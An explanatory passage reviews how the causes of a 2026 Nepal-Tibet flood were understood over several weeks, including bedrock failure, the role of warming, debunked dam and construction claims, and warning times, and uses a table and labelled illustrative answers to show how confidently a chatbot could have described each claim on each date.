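Some early posts blamed a burst glacial lake, a reasonable guess because a lake in Tibet had overflowed the year before and killed nine people. But scientists soon found no sign of a burst lake this time. Researchers at the International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development, in Kathmandu, came closer when they named an avalanche from a glacier as the likely cause (Shrestha and Arasu, 2026, *At least 160 killed and hundreds missing after flash floods*). A chatbot could have repeated their explanation, as long as it kept the word "likely" and named the researchers.

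One of the Kathmandu researchers said that day that debris was still blocking a river upstream and that the authorities feared a second flood. This was the day's most useful information, though it didn't concern the cause. On August 28 a newly formed lake in Tibet burst, and the river rose again.

Even casualty figures had to be read with their dates, because they changed quickly. The death toll was 160 at the end of the first day, and 903 in Nepal alone on August 31. Full Fact's *No, the Nepal flash flood was not a hoax* (2026) describes people who thought the disaster was fake because several news outlets had each reported 33 missing from a different place. Those were early counts that later changed, and some outlets had been slow to update them.

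### The rock under the ice

By the next day, glaciologists could see in satellite images that the mountain had lost rock as well as ice. *August 2026 Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026), a post on a glaciology website, describes a combined landslide and glacier collapse and predicts that the full chain of causes will take some time to work out. In Scientific American's *What caused the Nepal disaster* (2026), Dan Shugar, an Earth scientist at the University of Calgary, says "the glacier was only part of what failed". On August 28, HiRisk, a group of high-mountain experts, reported that a mass of bedrock had broken off at about 5,200 meters and taken the ice on top with it.

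A chatbot could have stated this as fact on the third day, because several scientists had reached the same conclusion from direct evidence. But it should have declined to say what made the rock give way, because nobody knew.

People kept citing the earthquake after the agency that first reported it had withdrawn the claim. On August 27 the Chinese Embassy in Nepal said an earthquake had triggered the avalanche. That same week, Bonik Barta's *Climate change boosted risk of devastating Himalayan flood, experts say* quoted Benjamin Horton, a dean at the City University of Hong Kong, who said the disaster could be a case of an earthquake interacting with the effects of warming. A chatbot searching on the third day could have found an embassy and a scientist apparently supporting each other. It would have had to check the latest version of the agency's report to learn of the withdrawal.

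HiRisk needed to qualify its account that debris dammed the river and formed a lake, which then burst and sent a wall of water downstream. Two days later, a team working for the Nepal Environment Society estimated that the flow had covered the 22 kilometers to the border in just over seven minutes. That leaves little time for a lake to fill and burst first, though one could have burst later and added to the flood. The team wanted fieldwork before deciding whether debris had blocked the river, according to The Pioneer's *Nepal floods were triggered by massive ice-rock avalanche, preliminary study finds* (2026).

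### Dams and Chinese construction

A Facebook video with 1.8 million views seemed to show a missile destroying a dam in Nepal. The Filipino fact-checking group VERA Files showed on August 28 that the video was made with AI (*Water dam collapse did NOT cause Nepal-Tibet flood*, 2026). Copies had been circulating since May, three months before the flood, so it could not have been footage of the disaster.

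The fact-checkers also stated as fact in their verdict that a "glacial collapse" had triggered the floods, citing the USGS, although the rest of the article used "may have". HiRisk published its finding about the bedrock the same day. The fact-checkers were right about the dam, but a chatbot that copied their whole verdict would have repeated an incomplete account of the trigger for as long as the page stayed online. It could have rejected the dam story without adopting their explanation of the trigger.

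Another post, with over 10.8 million views on X, blamed a Chinese hydroelectric plant under construction beside the glacier. Black Dot Research's *Did the construction of a Chinese hydroelectric facility cause the deadly Nepal-Tibet* (2026) traced the post's satellite image to its source and found that it shows the Rasuwagadhi border crossing. It found no credible evidence that construction had contributed to the floods, and rated the claim "likely false". That was the right level of confidence on September 2, since investigators hadn't yet examined the slope on the ground.

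Hydropower does matter to the death toll, though it didn't bring down the slope. Companies had built about a dozen projects along the rivers below the mountain, which put people in the path of the flood, and more than 900 hydropower workers were missing. A chatbot that answered only "hydropower had nothing to do with it" would have left that out.

### Why the bedrock finding didn't rule out warming

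Some commentators took the news about the bedrock as proof that climate change had played no part. They included Matthew Wielicki, whom the Trump administration had recently appointed to lead the US Global Change Research Program, and the British writer Matt Ridley, according to a review of the evidence by Keating, Tandon and colleagues (2026) for Carbon Brief on September 8. The finding did count against the simplest explanation, that a melting glacier had slid off a stable mountain.

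But warming affects rock too. At this height, ice in the cracks helps hold a slope together. Jakob Steiner, a geoscientist at the University of Graz, belongs to a team that has monitored frozen ground in the region since 2014. He says the ground has been thawing as high as 5,200 meters, about where the collapse began. The glacier also retreated about 450 meters between 1990 and 2020, which may have left the slope with less support. Meltwater can then get into the cracks and push the rock apart.

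Some of the other arguments for a link are weaker than they look:

- A 2025 study found that more than two-thirds of rock and ice avalanches in Asia's high mountains began where permafrost, or permanently frozen ground, was probable. But many of the steepest slopes there are high enough to have permafrost anyway, so the figure doesn't show that thawing caused the avalanches.
- Bethan Davies, a glaciologist at Newcastle University, points out that the disaster would have been much smaller without ice, which supplied water for the flood. That explains why the flood was so bad, but a cooler climate would have left more ice on the mountain.
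- Robert Rohde, chief scientist at the research group Berkeley Earth, found that the collapse followed the hottest August days at the site in records going back to 1940. He wrote that it would be "a hell of a coincidence" if warming weren't partly to blame. The timing is suggestive, but a hot week can't thaw rock tens of meters down. It is more likely to have sent extra meltwater into the cracks.

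Warming makes collapses like this one more likely, and a chatbot could have said so on the first day, as long as it added that nobody had yet confirmed what kind of event this was. By the second week, it could also have said that warming probably contributed. But no study had measured how much, and Steiner said the collapse could have happened without climate change.

### Why there may never be a definite answer

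Attribution studies usually rely on a record of similar events. Rock avalanches this large happen about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, according to an estimate reported by Heath (2026) in *Climate change a 'likely contributing factor' in deadly Nepal floods*. At that rate, 50 years of satellite images would have at most a 5% chance of containing one. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather wrote that a definitive attribution "may never be possible".

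The closest precedent is the February 2021 disaster at Chamoli, in the Indian Himalayas. About 27 million cubic meters of rock and ice fell from Ronti Peak, and the flood left more than 200 people dead or missing, according to Monash Lens' *The collapse of a mountainside triggered Nepal’s devastating floods*. The 2026 collapse was about four times as large, at 110 million cubic meters. Scientists who studied Chamoli concluded that they couldn't attribute it to climate change, but that a possible increase in such slope failures was probably related to warming. Scientists said much the same about Nepal in 2026.

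The evidence linking emissions to shrinking ice is much stronger than the evidence linking shrinking ice to this particular collapse. Skeptical Science's *What we can and cannot say about climate change* cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's finding that human influence is very likely the main driver of glacier retreat worldwide since the 1990s. Around Langtang, retreating glaciers broke into pieces, increasing their number from 58 to 115 between 1964 and 2023.

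In an interview with Johanna Son, Horton compared warming to smoking, which raises the risk of lung cancer but doesn't cause every case. The comparison is fair but limited. Doctors know that smoking raises the risk many times over, so they can say that most smokers who get lung cancer would not have gotten it otherwise. Nobody knows whether warming raised the risk of this collapse by a tenth or tenfold. Warming would need to have roughly tripled the risk to meet the 66% standard that Australian accident investigators use.

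### What came out after the second week

World Weather Attribution published its analysis, *Rapid Warming in the Himalaya Exacerbates Geohazard Cascades Beyond Adaptation Limits*, on September 17, without a probability ratio. The scientists explain that their conventional method is for a single, well-defined weather event, so they instead reviewed what could have weakened the slope. They describe climate change as "a destabilising factor" acting on a slope that was already geologically vulnerable, "rather than the fundamental cause". They did not determine whether the collapse would have happened without climate change, as Newsday's *Climate change made deadly Nepal glacier and rock collapse more likely* (2026) reports.

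According to the analysis, a different earthquake, the magnitude 7.8 one that struck Nepal in 2015, may have weakened the rock years before. A chatbot that had learned on the first day to reject "the earthquake" as an explanation would need to distinguish between the two.

Public statements went further than the analysis. Nepali Times' *Climate warming set off Nepal disaster* (2026) presents a destabilizing factor as the trigger. Friederike Otto, one of the scientists, told reporters there was "no doubt" that climate change was one of the drivers. She said it should therefore be part of discussions about "loss and damage", meaning climate harm that poorer countries want richer ones to help pay for. Nepal estimated that rebuilding would cost $4.78 billion. With that much money at stake, a chatbot has good reason to keep to the wording of the analysis.

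Nepal's government has also appointed a seven-member panel to establish what triggered the disaster, the sequence of events and whether climate change played a role, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal begins probe into what triggered Bhotekoshi disaster* (2026). The panel had two months to report, according to The Sentinel's *Nepal forms 7-member committee to determine origin, cause, sequence of events*. On October 6 its members were still debating what to call the disaster, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s disaster panel is debating what to call the Bhotekoshi floods* (2026), and the panel seems not to have published a report by early December.

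### Did anyone fail to warn?

Within a day, people were accusing China of failing to warn Nepal. The Chinese Embassy called this "fake news", according to Mathrubhumi's *China didn’t warn Nepal?* (2026). To support the accusation, someone would have to show that Chinese officials knew about the collapse in time and that a message from them would have reached people sooner. Nobody had shown either by the second week.

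The flood averaged about 30 kilometers an hour over the 130 kilometers to the town of Mugling, but near the mountain it was moving at over 160. The border post therefore had only minutes to react, no matter who was monitoring the flood. Keating and colleagues cite HiRisk for 30 kilometers an hour as the top speed, at which the flood would have taken 44 minutes to reach the border.

Places farther downstream had more time before the flood arrived. Nepal sent its alert at about 9:15, 38 minutes after the collapse (The Kathmandu Post, *Nepal sent its disaster alert 38 minutes after the glacier collapse*, 2026). By World Weather Attribution's timings, the flood had already destroyed the market town of Syabrubesi by then but may not have reached Betrawati, which was up to half an hour farther downstream. An earlier alert could therefore have saved lives in some towns, but probably very few in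 others.

The automatic river gauges were almost no help. At 8:40 the gauge at the border showed the water low and falling, and the flood destroyed the gauge before its next reading. Two more failed before the water reached their warning levels. Belbase (2026), in *Nepal disaster was a warning to fix its early-warning system*, credits a single phone call with saving thousands of lives, which is evidence that a warning could still work downstream.

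Others blamed inaction in the years before the floods. In Eco-Business' *Climate change warnings preceded Nepal disaster, say experts*, Anjal Prakash, a professor of public policy, says that the science was there but "the political will to act on it" was not. He may be right, but before saying so, a chatbot would need to identify a particular decision, such as refusing to pay for monitoring on this slope, and have evidence that a different decision would have gotten people out.

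### How the answers should have changed

The table sorts the main claims by what the evidence supported on each date.

| Claim | August 26 | August 28 | September 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake that morning set off the collapse | Qualify, then reject after the USGS correction | Reject | Reject |
| Bedrock failed beneath the glacier | Decline | Assert | Assert |
| Debris dammed the river, and the dam burst | Qualify | Qualify | Qualify |
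| Warming makes such collapses more likely | Assert, but say that the type of event is unconfirmed | Assert | Assert |
| Warming contributed to this collapse | Decline | Qualify: "may have" | Qualify: "probably" |
| The slope would have held without warming | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| A dam or Chinese construction caused the flood | Say there is no evidence | Reject the dam video; say there is no evidence about construction | Reject the dam video; call the construction claim likely false |
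| China failed to pass on a warning | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Nepal's alert came too late for places near the border | Decline | Decline | Assert |

The following answers are illustrations, not replies from a real chatbot. Each is dated, and the later ones state what has changed.

> **August 26, evening.** Floods on the Nepal–China border have killed at least 160 people. Researchers in Kathmandu think an avalanche from a glacier was the likely cause. The USGS first reported an earthquake, but now says the collapse shook the ground. Warming makes such collapses more likely in the Himalayas, but nobody has studied its role in this one. It is too early to say whether anyone failed to give a warning. A second flood is possible, so it is safer to stay away from the rivers.

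> **August 28.** This corrects the August 26 answer. Bedrock under the glacier gave way and took the ice with it. Nobody knows yet why the rock failed. Warming may have weakened it, but slopes like this can also fail without warming. The video of a missile hitting a dam is fake and older than the flood. China denies failing to warn Nepal, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle the question. Another lake has burst upstream, so it's safest to stay away from the rivers.

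> **September 8.** The August 28 explanation that bedrock failed first still holds. Warming probably contributed by thawing the slope and shrinking the glacier that supported it. No study has measured how much, and scientists may never know whether the slope would have held without warming. The claim that Chinese construction was responsible is likely false. The flood reached the border in about seven minutes, and Nepal's alert went out after 38 minutes, too late for the nearest towns. Nobody has shown that China had a warning to pass on. An attribution study or an official inquiry could change this answer.
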